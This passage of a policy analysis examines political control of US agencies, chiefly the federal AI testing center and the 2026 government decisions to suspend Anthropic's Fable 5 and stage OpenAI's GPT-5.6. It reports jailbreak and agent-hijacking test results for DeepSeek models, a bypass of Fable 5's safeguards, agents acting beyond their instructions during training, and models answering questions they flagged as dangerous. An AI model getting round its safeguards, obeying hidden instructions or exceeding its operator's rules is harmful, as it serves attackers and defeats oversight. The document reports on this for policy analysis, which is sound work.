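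The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, gained influence over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that one of the department's lawyers had talked in a meeting about the commission "rubber-stamping" designs that the Energy and Defense Departments had approved. Another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who wanted lighter regulation, resigned that summer after a White House meeting that made it clear the energy secretary was in charge. She cited family reasons, but people who had spoken to her said she was protesting or expected to lose the job anyway. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. Two Energy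 Department officials said the department's representative had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific item.

The technical judgment most clearly at stake concerns a radiation rule. For decades nuclear plants have had to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", not just within the legal limits. The industry calls this costly and says somewhat higher doses would still be safe. The energy secretary dropped the principle for his department in January 2026, partly to advance its talks with the NRC about relaxing radiation standards. In July the NRC proposed to remove it too and rely on fixed thresholds. Senators asked for the technical basis of each change in a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The revision covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. Evidence about low doses is hard to interpret, and experts could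 honestly support either rule. But the NRC took up the question while a department that promotes nuclear power was pressing for one answer.

The clearest measured change is in staffing. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). GAO's *Nuclear Power* put the net loss at about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026 and attributed most of it to voluntary retirements. GAO's count starts six months before Trump took office, and GAO says the NRC has long struggled to hire. Congress gave the NRC new powers in 2024 to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 the agency had used neither and had awarded performance bonuses to only 18 people.

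The effect of political control on licensing speed is unclear. An NRC official credited AI tools with shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, told Camacho that the agency had been getting faster before the overhaul. Some work slowed down, including a draft rule on fusion energy. The commissioners were ready to publish it in May 2025, but it went to the White House for review in July and was still there the following February.

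Nobody can yet measure the overhaul's effect on safety. The NRC's benchmark is no more than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the chance that the 94 running reactors would get through the next decade without such an accident is about 91 percent. If the overhaul doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 83 percent, so ten years without an accident would be very weak evidence that the changes were safe. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that accidents are now more likely unless companies, insurers and Congress do more. This prediction, based on how the institutions work, is plausible, partly because the industry has relied on a cautious regulator for decades and may have lost the habit of analyzing risk for itself.

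### The complaint that regulators are too cautious

Supporters of the overhaul think the NRC's independence was part of the problem. Officials face hearings and headlines if they license a reactor that later fails, but hardly anyone notices if they delay a safe one for five years, because the people who would have had cheaper or cleaner power don't know they missed out on it. Officials with secure jobs have little reason to correct for this, while a president has more reason to because presidents get blamed for electricity prices as well as accidents.

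The record gives this argument some support. Only two reactors that the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation, as Trump noted in his order. But the NRC licensed more than a dozen large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and utilities finished only those two. Ed Lyman, an industry critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists, blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. Slow licensing makes reactors more expensive, so both explanations may be partly right. Congress had already begun to fix the problem in 2024, when it passed a law requiring the NRC to work more efficiently but left the agency independent.

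The FDA did great harm by being too cautious in February 2020. Once the government declared an emergency, hospital and university laboratories needed the FDA's authorization to use their own coronavirus tests, and the CDC's test turned out to be faulty. The FDA relaxed its rule on February 29, after the country had lost several weeks when it could have been looking for cases. The FDA's commissioner has never had legal protection from being fired by the president. An agency can therefore be too cautious even when the president fully controls it. This suggests that the main causes of over-caution are the agency's legal duties and fear of blame, which may persist even if agencies lose their insulation from the president.

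Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine program that Trump launched in May 2020, is the best example of political drive helping a government program succeed. Manufacturers normally wait for trial results before mass-producing a product, but the government paid them to build capacity and make doses during the trials, accepting that it might have to throw the doses away. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, ran the program with Gustave Perna, an army general. The first vaccine reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, compared with a previous record of about four years for developing a vaccine.

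Political leaders supplied money, gave the work priority and accepted that some of the money would be wasted, which career officials could not have done on their own authority. The trials still enrolled tens of thousands of people and had to meet the FDA's standard. GAO's experts made a similar distinction. They said a politician may properly ask an agency to hurry or to put one project first, but they objected to distorting the science behind a decision. Trump did both to the FDA in the same year, and the push for speed worked much better than the push for hydroxychloroquine.

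The AI equivalent of Operation Warp Speed would be to give testers enough staff and computing power to finish a thirty-day evaluation in ten days. That would address much of the complaint about delay without changing the standard for passing.

### What recurs across the cases

Leaders often lost their jobs soon after a specific disagreement, as Bright, Hamilton, Monarez and perhaps Hanson did. In each case the administration could give another reason or none, so outsiders couldn't prove the motive, but colleagues could still take the removal as a warning.

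Political leaders also tried to control what agencies published, usually at the draft stage. Appointees read the CDC's articles before publication, and White House staff held up the FDA's vaccine guidance. The NRC's draft rules now become public only after the White House has agreed to them, so outsiders cannot see what it changed. Custom gave little protection, since the CDC dropped its unwritten practice in a single month. GAO's experts wanted such rules in writing so that staff could cite them. One warned that more openness can make officials less willing to give unpopular opinions. GAO did not test how well any of the safeguards work.

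Career staff went public when internal channels failed. The FDA's directors and the two booster skeptics published articles, and the three CDC officials resigned on the day the White House announced that Monarez was no longer director. Going public worked best in 2020, when the FDA's directors spoke before the decision and stayed in their jobs. Officials who resign in protest can speak freely, but the agency loses them.

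The FDA's staff could argue in public because the evidence was going to become public anyway. AI testers would find this harder because much of the government's cyber testing of AI models is classified. GAO notes that the law protects employees who disclose classified information only if they use confidential channels, such as an inspector general or Congress. An NSA evaluator who thought someone had softened a result could tell a congressional committee in private, but could not write a newspaper article about it.

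## The federal AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department created the federal testing center in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute. It has since been renamed twice. Its staff wrote guidelines for safe AI and tested new models. No law required developers to show them anything, so they relied on voluntary cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up to help, but Elon Musk's AI businesses did not, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025).

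In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart jointly published tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute also started a taskforce in which experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health worked together to test AI for dangers to national security.

### Threatened cuts and a new name

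Trump revoked Biden's AI order when he returned to office, but the institute survived. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. Two weeks later, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting staff on probation, which usually lasts a year. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new, and Meyer warned that the cuts might be fatal to it.

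The plan was not politicization in the strict sense, because a rule based on length of service doesn't depend on what anyone has found or whom they support. But it would have done the same damage. The institute was still working with American developers that September, when, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic said US and British government testers had found previously unknown weaknesses in their models.

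In May 2025 the administration was planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and a draft press release gave it largely the same duties as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June the administration announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He had already promised that the government would check models without regulating them, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

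Dropping the word "safety" from the center's name is weak evidence of politicization. Four months earlier, a British government with very different politics had renamed its own body the AI Security Institute and told it to stop working on bias and disinformation. The American center also kept its core work of testing whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

Two additions to the center's mission matter more. The center now assesses foreign models for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, a change of priorities that any president may make. It also represents the United States abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This advocacy conflicts with the center's testing role, because a finding that an American model was dangerous would give foreign governments a reason to regulate. Congress separated the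 regulation of nuclear power from its promotion to avoid this kind of conflict.

The center's reach grew after the renaming. By May 2026 its taskforce included more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported that the center signed testing agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. NIST said these built on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to match Commerce Department directives. At about the same time, NIST's consortium of outside organizations dropped "safety" from its name, a change NIST said would reflect new goals such as AI adoption, according to The National (2026).

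The center became CAISSI in autumn 2026 as part of the government's broader change in terminology, and NIST retitled its main AI page "Super intelligence." The center's listed duties stayed much the same, so the renaming is almost no evidence about its independence.

### Directors in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, to run the center. ABC News reported that he was fired within days, but the department's account is milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when the department chose someone else, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

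Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Mitchell wrote that the dispute would have made the appointment significant, but neither she nor the department gave it as the reason for dropping him.

It was reasonable to hesitate over Burns as director, because he had just left Anthropic and would be testing its models and its competitors' models. But the department presumably knew where he had worked when it chose him, so most likely someone objected late. If the objection was to a conflict of interest, the department was correcting a careless choice, but if it was to Anthropic's quarrel with the president, dropping Burns was a fairly pure case of politicization, because he had not yet done anything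 in the job that anyone could object to.

His replacement, Chris Fall, was a science administrator rather than a campaign worker. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Neither man had run the center before, and experience in the bureau was one of the traits associated with higher scores in Lewis's 2007 data. It is hard to say whether the center had more need of Burns's inside knowledge of frontier models or Fall's experience running a government science office.

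Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official then said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. But the department's April statement had called him the "next Director", and the text Mitchell quotes gives no time limit. Raman, who took over as acting head, is a former engineering dean at Purdue University and had been sworn in as NIST's director only on June 30. The department said it expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks, but in early December the center still had only its acting head.

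The vacancy looks more like neglect, or trouble recruiting, than a plan to control the center. An acting head who also runs all of NIST can't give the center much time. What happened to Burns may also have made recruiting harder, since any good candidate would know about it and want some assurance before leaving a well-paid job.

### The Action Plan's instructions on ideology

In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House directed the center to study leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. It directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to identify what could go wrong with their systems. It also directed agencies to buy language models only from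 developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias".

The instruction on Chinese models is mostly direction, because it concerns what to study. A government tester can reasonably study censorship in a model that American businesses download. But the choice is one-sided, because nobody asked the center to check whether American models repeat the American government's claims.

Editing the framework comes closer to politicization. The framework lists misinformation as a risk because its writers thought AI could produce a lot of it, and no new evidence had changed that. An administration can defend narrowing its guidance to fewer subjects, as the British government did. But readers can't tell whether a risk is missing because experts think it is small or because politicians dislike the subject.

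### Testing DeepSeek

The center released its first big evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The tests measured each model's ability, its cost, and how easily an attacker could misuse it through jailbreaking or hijacking. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Hijacking means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user.

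| What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Openly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | DeepSeek's most secure model 94%, American models 8% |
| Hijacking of agents | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey the attacker |
| Answers in line with misleading Chinese government claims, in one dataset | DeepSeek V3.1 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, American models 2 to 3% |

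The figures in the last row come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The center also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen about tenfold since January.

Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Some of the results were less dramatic. In English, for example, DeepSeek V3.1 gave two or three more misleading answers per hundred than the American models. As with the FDA's plasma announcement in 2020, the political framing came from an appointee presenting the work, and readers could compare it with the scientists' figures.

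Critics also attacked the analysis itself. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford accused NIST of deliberately blurring different ways of using the models. Using DeepSeek's own service sends data to servers in China, but downloading the model and running it on your own computer doesn't. Hartford objected that the center had counted downloads while warning about national security. He has an interest in the matter because he publishes open models with the safeguards removed, but he is right that the download figures don't show whether data reaches China.

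His objection is weaker against the test results. The slanted answers and the weakness to hijacking are built into the model, so they also affect a person running it at home. The jailbreak result is the most doubtful. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, concedes that anyone who runs an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. The 94 percent score therefore matters much more to a company that uses DeepSeek for customer service than to a criminal who has downloaded it.

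Better evidence on political influence is that the center reported findings its bosses would rather not hear. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, but also found it cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. The difference ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, according to NIST. Two of the nine ability tests used questions that the developers could not have trained on, which is good practice, and the center built one of those two tests itself. In July the center found that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model when it came out. It also appeared more resistant to hijacking than the other open Chinese models the center had tested.

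The British AI Security Institute tested the same models and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The American center found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older. The center's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 is slightly outside the British range, but it averages several subjects besides cyber. The two teams have worked together, so they may share some errors. Still, if anyone had pressured the center to make Chinese models look worse, the two teams' results would probably differ more.

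These findings are all about Chinese models, as is an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, for which NIST published a "CCP alignment score" measuring agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. When the center's testers found weaknesses in American models in 2025, the public learned of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose to disclose them. The published record is therefore fairly good evidence that the center can measure well, but almost no evidence about whether it would report bad news about an American company that the White House likes.

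### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Cairncross was one of them, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The center would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

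The reported reason was officials' growing worry that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. This is a serious argument, because a detailed report on what a model does well and which safeguards fail could help an attacker choose a tool. In public, however, a White House spokeswoman said only that AI policy was a whole-of-government effort.

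Security concerns can justify withholding methods and details, but it is harder to see how they justify withholding everything. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April the British institute tested Mythos and released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that security experts cited them widely. An ally with access to the same model evidently judged that it could publish some findings safely.

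The pause was also incomplete. The center released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, about five weeks after the Journal's story. It reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping develop cyberattacks, the sort of finding that would go unpublished under a strict security rule. Officials may have released it because GLM-5.2 was already free to download, which left little to protect, or because they were happy to publish bad news about a Chinese product. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the government has not published the rule. In late November, the assessment was still the latest evaluation on the center's page.

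Bureaucratic rivalry may also be a factor. Some officials thought that Trump's order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, and Gizmodo relays the Journal's view that the order was a win for Bessent and Cairncross. An official who gains control of AI testing has a reason to want a rival office to stop issuing its own assessments.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, copying four cabinet-level officials or agency heads and the White House chief of staff. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to protect critical infrastructure. He asked them, mostly for competitive reasons, to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He wrote that open findings help American researchers and companies build better tests, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

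The halt is the strongest evidence that the center has been politicized. Political leaders took control of whether the public sees technical findings, under an unpublished rule, and the one known exception concerned a foreign rival. The motive is unproven, and security was probably part of it, but the halt does the same harm whatever the motive. Hartford could criticize the DeepSeek report because he could read it, and some of his criticism was right. An error in an unpublished evaluation of an American model will remain until someone in the government notices it.

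### Work that went on

The center kept publishing advice on how to test and handle AI. In October 2026 it worked with the NSA and CISA to issue ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines such an incident as a significant action that nobody told the agent to take and that breaks the operator's rules or safeguards. The practices include shutting the activity down, keeping the evidence, telling the government and sharing information publicly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in November, contains the draft guidance on measuring uplift.

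This guidance is useful and takes expertise to write. It is also the safest kind of publication for an office under pressure, since advice on method can't embarrass a particular company.

In October, the center's private partner Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level training reviewed them. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. The roughly 30 frontier models it tested got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

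More worryingly, models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The partnership began in February 2025, when the institute seemed about to lose most of its staff, and it continued through both name changes. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions, while Scale could build more tests like this one in any field. Partners like Scale could keep some findings public when the center can't publish its own. But Scale has its own interests. It wants to sell testing to governments, and Meta, which develops AI models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025.

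### Ten million dollars a year

The center's budget limits what it can do, whoever runs it. An evaluator might cost the government $250,000 a year with benefits and overhead, though that is a guess and probably low for people with these skills. At that rate, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The British institute gets about eight times as much each year, and The Star puts the British government's total backing at £360 million, or about $480 million.

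The center's underfunding began before Trump returned to office. Congress set aside about $10 million for it in 2024, when Biden was president and Democrats held the Senate. Its budget has stayed small while AI models have become far more capable and the government has begun to rely on its test results. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has publicly asked for it to have more money and support. No one has reported a budget cut that followed an unwelcome finding.

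Some people hope that closeness to the White House will fix this, and their case is better than it may sound. According to Reuters, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months before the plan in October to move three of its senior officials, so the White House was not simply imposing itself on an unwilling department. Johnson reported in July that the White House had made the center's work one of its main ways to decide which models are a real leap in ability. The institute's narrow escape from abolition in 2025 suggests that an office the president's advisers use every week is harder to abolish than one they have forgotten.

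The move of the three officials is therefore ordinary reorganization on its face. The arrangement that former officials described to the Associated Press in November is more troubling because it was informal. When a formal order makes staff report to a White House office, everyone knows who may give them instructions, and Congress can request the paperwork. Without one, an adviser can suggest in a phone call that a result needs another look, and the record will show only that Raman approved the final version. Written rules of the kind GAO's experts wanted would help here.

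By November, seven months after Lutnick's invitation, the center had gained influence but its budget had not grown, although Congress sets the amount and rarely acts that fast. The White House normally sends Congress its budget request in February. If the 2027 request keeps the center's funding unchanged, the argument that proximity brings resources will look much weaker.

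## Government decisions on releasing AI models in 2026

The testing center measures models, but other officials decide whether a model reaches the public. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. Two weeks later, White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back a model it was about to launch. In both cases officials feared that people would use the models to break into computers. The cases are similar enough to check whether the government acts consistently, although it has kept most of its evidence secret.

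### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Trump signed the order on June 2, after infighting had delayed it for weeks. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft that the White House rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. The public launch comes after that, so a developer that used the whole process could wait well over a month.

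The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to build the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. The benchmark tests only cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but alarmingly good at biology.

The order's disclaimer about licensing is narrower than people often assume. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) states only that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, although a White House official later told Axios that the order bars it. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports. Lutnick could therefore impose a license requirement ten days later without contradicting the text, though developers who had relied on the disclaimer had some reason to feel misled. The order also gives nobody a right to sue if the government breaks its terms.

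On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the administration had finished the framework by its deadline. The next day officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The public knows what the framework contains only from people who heard about those meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Various officials would review each model, with no single office in charge. The government would store the models securely and log everyone who used them.

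The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials told companies they were considering adding them, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). The exclusion is convenient for developers, but it means the framework doesn't cover the releases that can't be undone.

The White House has a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark, because developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. It has a weaker case for hiding everything else. Firms that officials did not brief may stay out of the framework because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Semafor also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy, so not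 all critics of the secrecy want stricter regulation.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) said it wanted only the rules, the participants and the legal basis, not the classified thresholds. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, although in August an official had defended keeping it private by saying that not everything unclassified needs broadcasting. Officials may have classified some of it since, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

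### The June 12 order against Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April but kept it from the public, because the model could find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks. It gave selected companies access so that they could fix their own systems first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecom company at the government's request. The White House says it first threatened export controls at about this time, and the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before the next release.

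That release came on June 9. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic had told the government about the launch in advance. People close to the company disagree about whether officials approved it or just didn't object.

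Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Their names and complaints are not public. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate.

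An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national anywhere could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company cut off everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The company later added that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

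A British member of parliament quoted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Several European politicians took the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

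### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license for something. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. This time he cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology, which Commerce had never used before, according to an expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He also cited a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule does not seem to justify cutting off a hospital in Britain.

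It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it, since a user abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

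The government's best reply may be that users can copy a model by sending it a huge number of prompts and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Existing rules don't treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on them.

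Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision. Those departments normally review license applications, but the law doesn't require them to review "is informed" letters. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment. The earlier dispute over the telecom company makes his account plausible. When a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the federal testing center.

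### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials seem to have focused on how capable the underlying model was, while Anthropic focused on what Fable 5 had actually produced when its safeguards failed. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, so any hole in Fable 5's safeguards was alarming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

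Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She thought the researchers had mostly asked questions that network defenders would ask.

This evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor. But it comes mainly from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, and a minor jailbreak can lead to a more serious one. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique, though it was unclear what evidence they had. If they were right, the case for acting quickly was much stronger. Anthropic has said that the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

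The evidence most awkward for the government also comes from Anthropic, which reported that researchers at the federal testing center had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose perceived weakness had prompted the ban. The center could confirm or correct Anthropic's account, but officials had told it to pause its public reports.

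### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the administration what GPT-5.6 could do since before Anthropic's models went offline. In late June the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. They did so because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The source also said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

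OpenAI complied and opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). He also wrote that this was not the company's preferred way to release models in the long term. The testing center ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

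News outlets described this as a green light. A White House official objected in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release models. This is legally true, because OpenAI had received no order, but the company had just watched a competitor lose its two best models in an evening. In July, Kessler was blunter, telling the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in Trump's order.

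The Center for American Progress argues that the two cases together amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. Its argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but a licensing system normally has rules that applicants can read. As of October, Adam Conner, the center's vice president for technology policy, was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

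### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Critics suspect retaliation because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed in February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

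In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American business. The military had to stop using Anthropic's models, and contractors could not use them on Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, and on August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration's position, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

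The ruling makes retaliation in June more plausible but doesn't prove it, because it concerns another department and another decision. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, and a White House official both denied any connection. Relations had also improved in the spring, when the administration approved Anthropic's partner list. Commerce lifted the controls in under three weeks, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt the company could have waited much longer.

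Remarks officials and their allies made to reporters are harder to dismiss. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they complained that Anthropic had not learned how to talk to the administration, and one source suggested that a change of attitude might solve the problem. The administration also regarded a security expert the company had enlisted as a "radical Democrat". Officials may be able to judge from a company's tone whether it will fix a problem promptly, but an expert's party has no bearing on whether a safeguard works.

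### The case for the officials

The decision may have been defensible even if some officials disliked Anthropic. The company had spent two months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release. Amazon then told officials that the safeguards on the public version had a flaw. Sacks said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Other officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of calls.

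Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the view that the government should stop a dangerous ability from spreading first and argue about the technical details later. A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose withdrawing a safe model for a few weeks does 1 unit of harm and leaving a dangerous one available does 50. Withdrawal is then better whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2 percent. The Center for American Progress, one of the system's harshest critics, concedes that the government's action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

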